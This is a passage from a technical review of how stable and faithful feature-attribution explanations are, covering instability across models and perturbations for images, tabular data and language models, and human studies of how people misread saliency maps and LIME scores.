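Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender by creating 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and training 25 models on them. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, the top reason for the denial depended on which model produced the explanation. The data was artificial, and the researchers chose the correlation between the kinds of income.

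They also report preliminary figures for language models. They made ten variants of DistilBERT, a small language model, by adding random noise to its attention weights, which control how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on the others. They then ranked tokens by the attention they received. Of 59 pairs of neighboring tokens in ten sentences, 88% swapped rank in more than 10% of comparisons. After ordinary training with five different seeds, the figure was 14.5%. One of the pairs that swapped was "not" and "bad".

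The lower figure is more realistic, because developers do not normally add noise to finished models. But with only five models, a pair exceeds the 10% threshold if just one model differs from the other four. Attention weights also differ from SHAP scores, and the theorem's setup does not fit words in a sentence well. Caraker and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive and do not present it as an extension of the proof.

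Since no ranking can have all three properties, they recommend giving up completeness. A developer can train many models, average their scores and report a tie when the average cannot separate two features. In synthetic data, averaging over 25 models reduced the swap rate within correlated groups to below 1%. For the two measures of tumor size, the swap rate was still about 30% with 25 models. The averaged scores also describe what such models tend to learn, so they may not match the particular model that turned an applicant down.

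### From possible to likely

None of these proofs establishes how often attributions change in practice. Caraker and colleagues assume that models with opposite rankings exist, so they measured how common such models are by training 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. A dataset counted even if only one pair was unstable, and most of the datasets came from a benchmark collection that may not resemble the data companies use.

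The curvature argument also doesn't show how often attributions change in everyday use. The gradient of the lender's formula reverses only when the two amounts are nearly equal. If both amounts are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a change of at most 0.01 in each can reverse the gradient for about 4% of applications and has no effect on the rest. A large image classifier has a great many kinks, and its input can cross them in thousands of directions. This explains why an adversary might find a small change to the input that produces a very different attribution map, but not how close an ordinary photograph is to a kink or whether ordinary camera noise would push it across.

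## Measurements of how much attributions change when the input is altered

To estimate how often attributions change, researchers slightly alter many inputs and compare the scores before and after. They usually try to keep the model's prediction the same. Their results vary widely because the studies use different alterations and different measures of change.

### How researchers measure stability

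Suppose a lender's model has five inputs. A small change to one application leaves the decision the same but gives new attribution scores:

| Feature | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 1 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Debt | 0.28 | 2 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Years in job | 0.20 | 3 | 0.16 | 4 |
| Savings | 0.12 | 4 | 0.18 | 3 |
| Rent | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that stay in the top k after the input is altered. Before the change, the top three are income, debt and years in job. After it, they are debt, income and savings. Two of the three stay, so the overlap is 67%. The overlap depends on k, and the same scores give 0% for the top one and 100% for the top two. Two unrelated rankings of five features share 60% of their top three on average, so 67% is barely better than chance. For the top 1,000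 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the overlap expected by chance is only about 2%.

Spearman rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If $d_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moves and $n$ is the number of features, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. In the example, four features move one place each, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

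Neither measure takes account of how far the input moved. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a local Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the attribution by the change in the input. If $a(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, the estimate is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\|a(x) - a(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

A search program looks for the nearby input $x'$ that makes this ratio largest. In the example, the scores change by about 0.079, the square root of the summed squared differences. If the application changed by 0.02 on a standardized scale, the ratio is about 3.9. No particular value counts as good, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate only to compare methods. These comparisons still require care, because doubling all of a method's scores doubles its estimate.

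A method can score perfectly on all three measures and still be useless. For example, software that ignores the model and gives every applicant the "before" scores from the table would always have a top-k overlap of 100%, a rank correlation of 1 and a Lipschitz estimate of 0. But it would give the same explanation to an applicant denied because of debt and another denied because of low income. A stability score is therefore worth little without separate evidence that the attribution is faithful to the model.

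### Image experiments from 2017 and 2018

In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues made the measurements that critics cited two years later. They used 512 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A small network called SqueezeNet classified all of them correctly. They explained each prediction with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which is related to relevance propagation and compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. The predicted label stayed the same when the images were altered, and the network's confidence did not change significantly.

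They first moved every pixel value randomly up or down by 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On average, under 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whichever method they used. But the random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although small pockets within them shifted.

These two findings are compatible. A bright patch on a dog's face may cover several thousand pixels with similar scores, and noise can reorder those pixels without moving the patch. Someone looking at the two heatmaps might notice little difference. The 30% figure therefore overstates the problem for a person who reads the map as a picture, but not for software that uses only the top-ranked pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues found that visible change corresponded most closely to how far the map's center of mass moved.

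They also used optimized perturbations, which are computed to disturb the explanation as much as possible within the same size limit. One kind was designed to lower the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another to move the attribution's center of mass. Both reduced rank correlation and top-1,000 overlap far more than random noise did, and the second kind produced the most visible changes. A third kind was designed to move the attribution to a chosen region. In a photograph that the network correctly labeled as a trailer truck, the highlight moved from the truck to a cloud above it under all three attribution methods. Integrated gradients was the hardest of these methods to disturb.

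The maps were more stable on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues took this as support for their argument that attributions become more fragile as the number of input features grows. However, they also used a different network for CIFAR-10, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of input size.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods on a network that classified MNIST digits. When they added random noise to a digit, the predicted probability barely changed, but the attributions varied considerably. The changes were sometimes dramatic for LIME and for occlusion, a method that covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the output falls. They then searched for the small change to each of 100 digits that most altered its attributions. Every method was significantly affected, and LIME was affected most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola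 think LIME is less stable because it scores whole patches and keeps only a few of them, so a small change in the input can add or remove an entire patch.

They also tested a larger network on photographs. For one picture of a bull mastiff, they found an almost indistinguishable copy. The network gave both pictures the same label, with a probability of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the copy, but their plain gradient maps were very different.

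Random sampling can also inflate LIME's Lipschitz estimate. LIME draws a new random set of altered copies of the input each time it runs, so its scores can differ even when the input is the same. Dividing such a difference by a very small change in the input gives a large ratio, even though the input change did not cause the difference.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured this variation without changing the input. They ran each method 50 times on every record in a sample of 50 from each of four tabular datasets. They then counted how many of the top-ranked features had scores that stayed clearly apart from one another across the runs. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's for every record in two of the datasets, and for 74% and 96% of records in the other two. In the first two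 datasets, SHAP gave practically the same scores on every run because it used enough samples. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of instability by using more computation, but not instability that comes from the model.

### Ordinary image damage and designed changes

Hospital images often have poor contrast or compression artifacts but rarely contain perturbations designed to mislead. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, using skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays with eight networks and ten attribution methods. For the ordinary damage, they simulated lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle, which is grainy sensor noise. For the designed changes, they changed each pixel by at most 2 on the 255-point scale and required the prediction to stay the same.

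One measure was structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and spatial pattern of two maps and equals 1 when they are identical. The table shows the averages for three combinations of model and attribution method on the skin photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer, a newer design that relates all parts of the image to one another. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM, and AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation for transformers.

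| Method and network | Designed change | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad on ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| AttnLRP on ViT | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Grad-CAM++ was stable under ordinary damage but unstable under designed changes, as the curvature argument would suggest. AttnLRP showed the opposite pattern. The designed changes were tiny, while compression and speckle altered the images much more, so designed changes do not always affect attributions more than ordinary damage does. A high score in the first column may also mean only that the search failed to find a damaging change that a better search might find.

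SmoothGrad's scores are almost the same in all four columns, possibly because much of the difference comes from its own random noise, which is new on every run. Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad was the most robust method for convolutional networks overall, but comparing two runs on the same undamaged image would show how much of the remaining change comes from the input.

The ordinary damage also affected ResNet-50's predictions. Its accuracy was 91% on the original skin photographs and 90% at lower contrast, but only 77% after compression and 73% with speckle. The compression and speckle columns therefore include many images for which the network probably gave a different answer, and the explanation should change when the answer does. The contrast column is the best evidence on stability under ordinary damage, and Grad-CAM++ changed little there.

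The ranking of methods also depended on the measure. Under JPEG compression, Grad-CAM++ had better structural similarity than SmoothGrad and better spatial agreement, a measure that treats highlights on neighboring pixels as a near match. By straight-line distance between the maps, SmoothGrad was more stable, at 9.6 compared with 25.9 for Grad-CAM++. Distance depends on how much of the image a map highlights and how strongly, so this gap may partly reflect how the two methods draw their maps. A developer who reports only one measure can therefore make either method look more stable.

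Stability also depends on the network. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods on ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Using ImageNet and ten medical datasets, they measured sensitivity, the largest change found in the map under small perturbations of the image. Occlusion had a sensitivity of 0, a perfect score, on ResNet-50, but 0.467 on the transformer and 0.494 on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zero to occlusion sliding its window in a fixed pattern with no randomness. That explains why two runs on the same image agree, but not why the map stays the same when the image changes. The window was also just as fixed on the other two networks.

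Their results also confirm that the most faithful method is not always the most stable. One of their faithfulness tests reveals the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the network's confidence returns. Grad-CAM did best on this test for the transformer, but its sensitivity was 0.40, compared with 0.15 for integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies. Across all the methods, faithfulness on another test varied little while sensitivity varied by nearly a factor of ten, so a method's stability indicated almost nothing about its faithfulness.

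### Tabular data

Adding random noise is a questionable way to test attributions on tabular data. It can create impossible records, such as a 20-year-old applicant who has held the same job for 30 years, and the model's behavior on those records may not matter. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) instead moved each record partway toward typical records nearby. They kept only the altered copies that received the same prediction as the original, then averaged the rank correlations between the original's attribution and those of the copies. The scores were higher than those from random noise, so random-noise tests probably overstate instability in practice.

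The study tested neural networks on eight public datasets. Its main attribution was a ranking that combined DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. It left out LIME, SHAP and plain gradients because earlier work had found them unstable, so its results describe methods that were expected to do comparatively well. A record was classed as non-robust if its average correlation was below 0.80, and as uncertain if its average correlation was above 0.80 but similar records tended to score lower.

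| Dataset | Records tested | Robust | Uncertain | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 10,000 | 79.1% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Beans | 500 | 74.6% | 7.2% | 18.2% |
| Bank marketing | 1,000 | 65.2% | 7.1% | 27.7% |
| Adult | 1,000 | 63.4% | 7.1% | 29.5% |
| Home-equity credit | 500 | 62.8% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Cancer | 50 | 62.0% | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| White wine | 200 | 7.5% | 26.5% | 66.0% |
| Mushroom | 400 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

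In six of the eight datasets, between 15% and 30% of attributions were unstable under realistic changes to the input. In the credit data, they were unstable for more than one applicant in four. Accurate predictions do not guarantee stable attributions. The networks classified every mushroom correctly, yet almost none of the attributions for the mushroom data were stable.

Vascotto and colleagues attribute the low results for wine and mushrooms to using the same 0.80 threshold for every dataset. Combining the three methods by averaging their scores instead of their rankings also had a large effect, raising the robust share of wine records from 7.5% to 56.5% and lowering the share of bank records from 65.2% to 44.6%. The percentages are therefore better for finding doubtful records within one dataset than for stating how unstable attributions are in general.

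### Text and language models

Text is harder to alter slightly, because even one new word changes the input. Researchers usually replace words with synonyms or rephrase whole passages. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, to classify a text as positive or negative. They used SHAP to score the words in short movie-review sentences and longer reviews. To alter the text, they gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a dictionary synonym.

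The score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of pairs of texts with the same label. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of values are proportional and 0 when they have no overall relationship. For BERT on the short sentences, the average fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 after the replacements, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.021). It fell from 0.1995 to 0.1792 for RoBERTa and from 0.0061 to 0.0047 for DistilBERT.

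Sakib and colleagues compare different sentences that share a label, such as two positive reviews, rather than a sentence with its own paraphrase, so the drop, though real, does not measure stability in the sense used for images. Two positive reviews can praise different things in different words, so there is little reason to expect similar scores, and the similarity was close to zero even before any replacement. A direct test would compare each word's score with the score of its synonym in the rewritten sentence. That test could show large changes in every sentence's attributions even if the average similarity between sentences barely moved, or small changes even if the average moved a lot.

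In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test for models that write text. They gave GPT-2 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with background passages. They then duplicated, paraphrased or reordered the passages and compared the attributions only when the model's output stayed the same. The attributions scored whole blocks of the prompt, such as a passage or the question, rather than single words.

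They compared three methods. The first used the attention that GPT-2 gave to each block. The second, perturbation, removed one block at a time and measured the effect on the output. The third was their own method, RISE, which credits a block only for information that the other blocks do not contain:

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, T \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

Here $C_i$ is the block, $T$ is the model's output, $C_{\setminus i}$ is the rest of the prompt, and $I$ measures how much the block helps to predict the output once the rest is known. The table shows results from a test with 20 examples. The last column shows how much a method splits or inflates credit when the same content appears twice, and lower values are better.

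| Method | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap | Effect of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

RISE was the least stable method by both standard measures. Sengupta and colleagues argue that this is expected, because credit should shift when a passage becomes redundant. They add that the high stability of the other two methods is misleading, and two of their results support that. In an example prompt, perturbation gave 92% of the credit to the question. Removing the question ruins the answer whatever the passages contain, so a method that always credits the question will look very stable, even though it is close to the useless constant attribution.

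Attention had the highest top-5 overlap. But in a separate test with 30 examples, removing the blocks that attention ranked highest harmed the answer less, on average, than removing the ones it ranked lowest. A faithful method should show the opposite. The results varied widely between examples, so this is weak evidence about attention in general.

The case for RISE is also weak. Sengupta and colleagues claim that it suppresses duplicates best, but attention did better in their own table. In the 30-example test, RISE and perturbation had identical average scores. Sengupta and colleagues also prove, and present as an advantage, that if the passage containing the answer appears twice, both copies score zero because each is redundant given the other. An auditor who relied on those scores could conclude that the model had ignored the passage it used.

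The overlap figures may also be inflated. The example prompt has only five blocks, and if the test prompts were about that size, even unrelated rankings would share most of their top five. These results illustrate how a stability score can mislead, but GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so they do not show how stable attributions are for current language models.

### When a changed attribution is an error

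If two runs on the same input give different scores, the difference is an error in the attribution method, because neither the model nor the input has changed. A difference that follows a change in the input is harder to judge, because the basis for the model's output may have changed too, as it does for the lender who offers the larger of two amounts.

An engineer can check an attribution by changing the input it explains and rerunning the model. If the attribution ranks savings highest, for example, the engineer can lower the savings figure and see whether the offer falls. If it doesn't, the attribution is wrong. The stability studies mostly report averages over many inputs and do not check each case this way, so their figures mix attribution errors with real changes in the model's behavior.

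When words in a text are replaced, some change in the attributions is unavoidable. If "decent" replaces "not bad," the word "not" is no longer there to score. Moving its credit to "decent" is consistent with the meaning, but a measure that compares scores position by position would count the move as instability.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, with relevant noise that differs from picture to picture. An engineer debugging the classifier wants to see the noisy pixels because they affected the output. Someone who wants to understand both the classifier and the subject needs the features that the classifier uses consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an explanation for this second purpose may have to be even more stable than the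 model. But such an explanation would hide the reliance on noise, which might be the most important thing to know before deciding whether to use the classifier.

Instability can also be a useful warning. Vascotto and colleagues trained three networks of different sizes on each dataset and checked how often their predictions disagreed. For the home-equity data, the networks disagreed on 17.8% of the records with stable attributions and 43.6% of those with unstable ones. For the Adult data, the figures were 6.2% and 19.3%. In these two datasets, unstable attributions often marked cases that were hard to decide, which a lender could send to a person for review. For the bean and cancer data, however, the networks disagreed about equally often in both groups.

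### Training networks to give steadier maps

Developers can make an attribution more stable by averaging it, as SmoothGrad does, or by changing the network. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed the network in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They began with adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the network fail and teaches it to give the same answer when an image changes slightly. They then added feature-map smoothing, which blurs the activations in an early layer so that sharp local variations affect the gradient less.

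They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), then compared the maps on 1,000 images per dataset that all three versions of the network classified correctly. The table gives each version's accuracy and two scores for plain gradient maps. The output stability score compares the change in a map with the change in the network's raw class scores, and lower is better. The faithfulness score measures how much removing the highest-scoring pixels lowers performance, and higher is better.

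| Measure | Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Output stability | Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Faithfulness | Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
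| | CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| | ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Whether the maps became more stable depends on the measure. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images, adversarial training made the maps more similar to the originals, and smoothing increased the similarity further. But adversarial training made the maps less stable as measured by the output stability score. Smoothing partly offset this, but the maps were still slightly less stable than with ordinary training in all three datasets. The same was true of integrated gradients.

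Faithfulness stayed about level or improved for plain gradients. For integrated gradients, it improved on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette but fell from 0.32 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST.

The main drawback was that the smoothed networks were less accurate than ordinary ones, by about 10 percentage points on the first two datasets and almost 30 points on ImageNette. But on CIFAR-10 images that a program had altered to cause mistakes, their accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 4.8% for ordinary networks. The drawback may be acceptable in a system that has to withstand tampering, but it's hard to justify if the only goal is better-looking explanations.

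Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students saw a map from each version of the network without knowing which was which. They rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they trusted the classification based on the explanation. The average was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. Their ratings of whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08, 2.99 and 3.33, in the same order. Shown the three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand.

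These ratings measure stated trust, not reliance or calibrated trust, because the students made no decisions with the model's help. Almost all of the increase in trust came from adversarial training, and smoothing added only 0.06. Students praised the smoothed maps for highlighting important features without much noise. One wrote that such a map "better matches the object," but a student who judged the map by their own idea of what the network should look at would say the same. On CIFAR-10, the network with the most trusted maps misclassified 19.2% of test images, compared with 9.1% for the network with the least trusted maps.

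## Experiments on what people conclude from attributions

To test whether people draw the right conclusions from attributions, researchers can choose a model whose behavior they already know, show people its attributions, and compare people's conclusions with that behavior.

People can go wrong with attributions in at least three ways. For example, a loan officer may see a chart with a bar for how much each of an applicant's features affected a prediction. The officer may misread the chart, perhaps by giving more weight to a bar because its label is in capital letters. The officer may also read every bar correctly but assume that "postcode" mattered because of local house prices, when the chart doesn't show why it mattered. Or the officer may barely look at the bars and accept the prediction because it came with an explanation. A clearer chart could prevent misreading, but it would not help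 an officer who barely looks at it.

### Cabs, cucumbers and captions

The charge of confirmation bias comes from an experiment by Kim and colleagues. They wrote captions on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, made four versions of this dataset with different amounts of caption noise, and trained a network on each. With no noise, every photograph of a cab carried the word "cab." With 30% noise, each photograph had a 30% chance of carrying a random word, such as "rabbit," instead. With 100% noise, every caption was random, so a network could learn nothing useful from them.

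A network trained with accurate captions might recognize a cab from the picture, the word or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on photographs without captions. They reasoned that accuracy would stay high if a network had relied on the picture and fall if it had relied on the caption. By this test, all four networks relied more on the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, whether they relied more on the picture or the caption depended on the amount of noise.

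They then recruited 50 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw saliency maps from one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise. The worker did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two attribution methods (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, each on a ten-point scale. The worker also rated their confidence in these answers on a five-point scale.

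The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings either showed no significant difference between the two or favored the wrong one. They saw no difference in importance even for cabs from the network trained with 100% noise, although the captions had been useless to that network throughout its training. Workers were also very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

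The reported results do not quite support the later claim by Ghorbani and colleagues that people given identical explanations "confidently find evidence for completely contradicting conclusions." An average of 52% could mean that workers looking at the same map disagreed with one another, or that they mostly agreed, correctly for some maps and wrongly for others. There is some sign of the second, because whenever workers got the right answer from one of the two attribution methods, they failed to get it from the other.

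The experiment is also weak evidence of confirmation bias. Kim and colleagues did not ask workers beforehand what they expected the networks to use, so we cannot tell whether the wrong answers matched their expectations. Most people probably expect a network to recognize a cab by looking at the cab. Yet workers who saw cab maps from the network trained with accurate captions rated the caption as more important. They seem to have followed the map, or misread it, against their expectations. The confidence result is more useful because it suggests that workers did not notice when they had misunderstood a map. But they rated confidence in their own answers, not trust in the network, so the experiment cannot show whether attributions raise trust.

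The sample was small. Fifty workers did six tasks each, and even if all 300 judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. The experiment covered only three classes and two attribution methods, and no group answered without maps. The test on caption-free photographs is also imperfect. High accuracy shows that the network can classify the pictures without captions, but it might still use a caption when there is one. This problem does not affect the network trained on random captions.

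Kim and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, TCAV, which scores how much a concept, such as the caption, matters to a whole class. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of the caption-free test. However, Kim and colleagues compared these scores directly with people's readings of saliency maps and did not ask workers to interpret the TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people would do better with TCAV.

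### Misreading a highlighted sentence

Schuff and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, studied misreading on its own by removing the model. They showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences, with every word highlighted in a shade of red. The workers believed that a darker shade meant the word was more important to an AI system, and they rated the importance of one underlined word per sentence. The shades were random, so any consistent link between the ratings and a word's length, meaning or position must have come from the readers.

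The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly understood the display, but other properties also had an effect. Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, using a fact-checking task and random shades again. They then repeated it with 60 people, using English reviews and real scores from integrated gradients. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect.

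| Property | English reviews, random scores | German fact checking, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How late the sentence came in the series | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's shade within its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |
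| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |

Word length was the only one of these properties that affected ratings in all three studies. A longer word has a larger colored box, which probably makes it look more important. In the first study, however, the effect reversed for words of more than about eight letters. People also gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and their ratings rose as they worked through the series.

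The effect of a word's meaning, however, cannot come from the size or color of its box. Workers gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, whatever the shade. Schuff and colleagues think that people answered an easier question, what would matter to them, instead of what mattered to the model. One worker gave a red period a lower rating because it was unclear why a period would be important. This substitution resembles confirmation bias, but the effect of meaning was significant in only one of the two studies that tested it.

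*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) used Wikipedia sentences to reproduce several of the other effects: those of word length, order in the series, capital letters and grammatical role. These effects appeared with both random scores and real SHAP values.

Schuff and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first replaced the highlights with a bar chart that gave every word the same drawing area, which removed the effect of word length. The second kept the highlights but made them lighter for words that people would probably overrate and darker for words they would underrate. This removed the drift in ratings over the series but produced a new distortion related to word length, about as bad as the old one. Neither remedy fixed most of the other problems. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bar chart to stop people from judging words relative to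 their neighbors, because each bar has a fixed top and bottom, but it did not. They suspect that the influence of people's own beliefs varies so much that any correction would have to be tailored to each person.

### Filling gaps with expectation

People can also read a display correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants often understood which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the prediction, but four also treated the scores as advice on how to change the features. If a lender's model favors medium-sized loans and an applicant's requested amount gets a score of −10, the applicant cannot tell from that score whether to ask for more or less.

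Some displays in the same study instead showed how the prediction would change as one feature varied. All the participants tried to work out from the slope or shape of the curves which feature mattered most, although the curves did not show that. Other types of explanation may therefore also lead people to guess at things the explanation does not show.

People also guess how a model works when they have no explanation. *CoAX* (2026) examined how 20 undergraduates reasoned about a model that judged the quality of alcoholic drinks from five attributes. Without an explanation, the students estimated how much each attribute counted and in which direction, then mentally added up their estimates. One student assumed that "vinegar taint" mattered and ignored the rest. Attributions may lead people to some wrong conclusions and still leave them better informed than guessing would, so experiments need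 a comparison group that sees no attributions.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, included such a group and also measured what people believed before and after. They recruited 607 people online to play an investment game for real money. In each round, an investor had 10 units of play money and saw ten facts about a borrower, such as gender, patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. The investor could keep the 10 units or invest them, ending the round with 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their repayment decisions in an earlier study.

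Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers without help. They then made decisions about 20 others with help from a model that was right about 70% of the time. About half the participants saw only the model's predictions, while the rest also saw LIME scores for the ten facts, drawn as red and green bars. Finally, everyone decided about the first ten borrowers again without help. Participants never learned how any investment turned out, so they could not discover from experience which facts were useful.

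The table shows how seeing the bars affected people's decisions. The second column gives the average size of the LIME score for each trait. The third and fourth give the change in the trait's influence on investment, in percentage points per standard deviation of the trait.

| Trait | Average size of LIME score | Change while the bars were visible | Change after the bars were gone |
|---|---|---|---|
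| Competitiveness | 0.13 | +7.9 | +5.2 |
| Patience | 0.07 | +3.9 | +2.1 |
| Gender | 0.07 | +4.9 | +2.7 |
| Agreeableness | 0.03 | −4.7 | No significant change |

While the attribution bars were on the screen, people mostly followed them, giving more weight to competitiveness, patience and gender and less to agreeableness. Afterward, they continued to give extra weight to the first three traits but went back to relying heavily on agreeableness. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, with people keeping the lessons that supported their existing beliefs and dropping the one that contradicted a strong belief. This pattern appeared mainly among participants who thought the model was right at least 75% of the time, while the others barely changed their beliefs.

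There are other possible explanations. A strong belief should change less than a weak one, even for someone who weighs evidence perfectly, and 20 predictions from a model that is wrong 30% of the time are not overwhelming evidence. People may also remember long bars better than short ones. The interpretation depends mostly on the result for agreeableness. Openness also had short bars, but it did lose influence. Bauer and colleagues suggest people were willing to change their minds about openness because they had cared less about it to begin with. In their data, people who had initially ranked agreeableness as the most important trait seemed more resistant to the bars than everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant.

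Even so, this experiment is better evidence of confirmation bias than the caption experiment, because it has a comparison group and a measure of prior beliefs. It also shows that an attribution can affect decisions people later make without the model. That could be useful if the model has found something true. But investors who saw the bars also became warier of men in general, and Bauer and colleagues warn that such explanations could reinforce stereotypes.

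Participants who saw the bars overrode the model's prediction in 27.8% of cases, compared with 22.6% for those who did not. The two groups gave almost the same estimates of the model's accuracy, at 70.6% and 71.8%.

### Accepting a prediction because it has an explanation

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people believe predictions that come with explanations. It used 950 crowd workers, 50 in each of 19 studies. In the agreement task, a worker saw a photograph and an explanation of the network's prediction, then judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the name of the predicted class so that workers had to rely on the explanation and not on their own knowledge.

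The study compared four kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, but BagNet is a network designed to predict the class whose heatmap has the highest total. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explain a prediction by matching parts of the photograph to similar patches from training images. The table shows how often people believed the predictions.

| Explanation | Photographs | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed |
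|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People believed more than half of the incorrect predictions with every kind of explanation. When shown Grad-CAM heatmaps for bird images, they were only 5 percentage points more likely to believe a correct prediction than an incorrect one.

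Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the term does not fit well because most participants probably had no prior belief about which bird was in the photograph. It looks more like a general willingness to accept a computer's suggestions. The task also cannot show that the explanations caused that willingness, because no group judged the predictions without them. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the class names were hidden.

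In a harder task, people saw four possible predictions side by side, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the network was wrong, they could still identify which of the four classes it had chosen 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps therefore gave people some idea of what the network had predicted, but almost no help in finding the right answer when it was wrong.

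People also seem to have misread BagNet's heatmaps. They only had to find the heatmap with the most red to identify the network's prediction, but on birds they succeeded 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The four heatmaps probably looked too similar.

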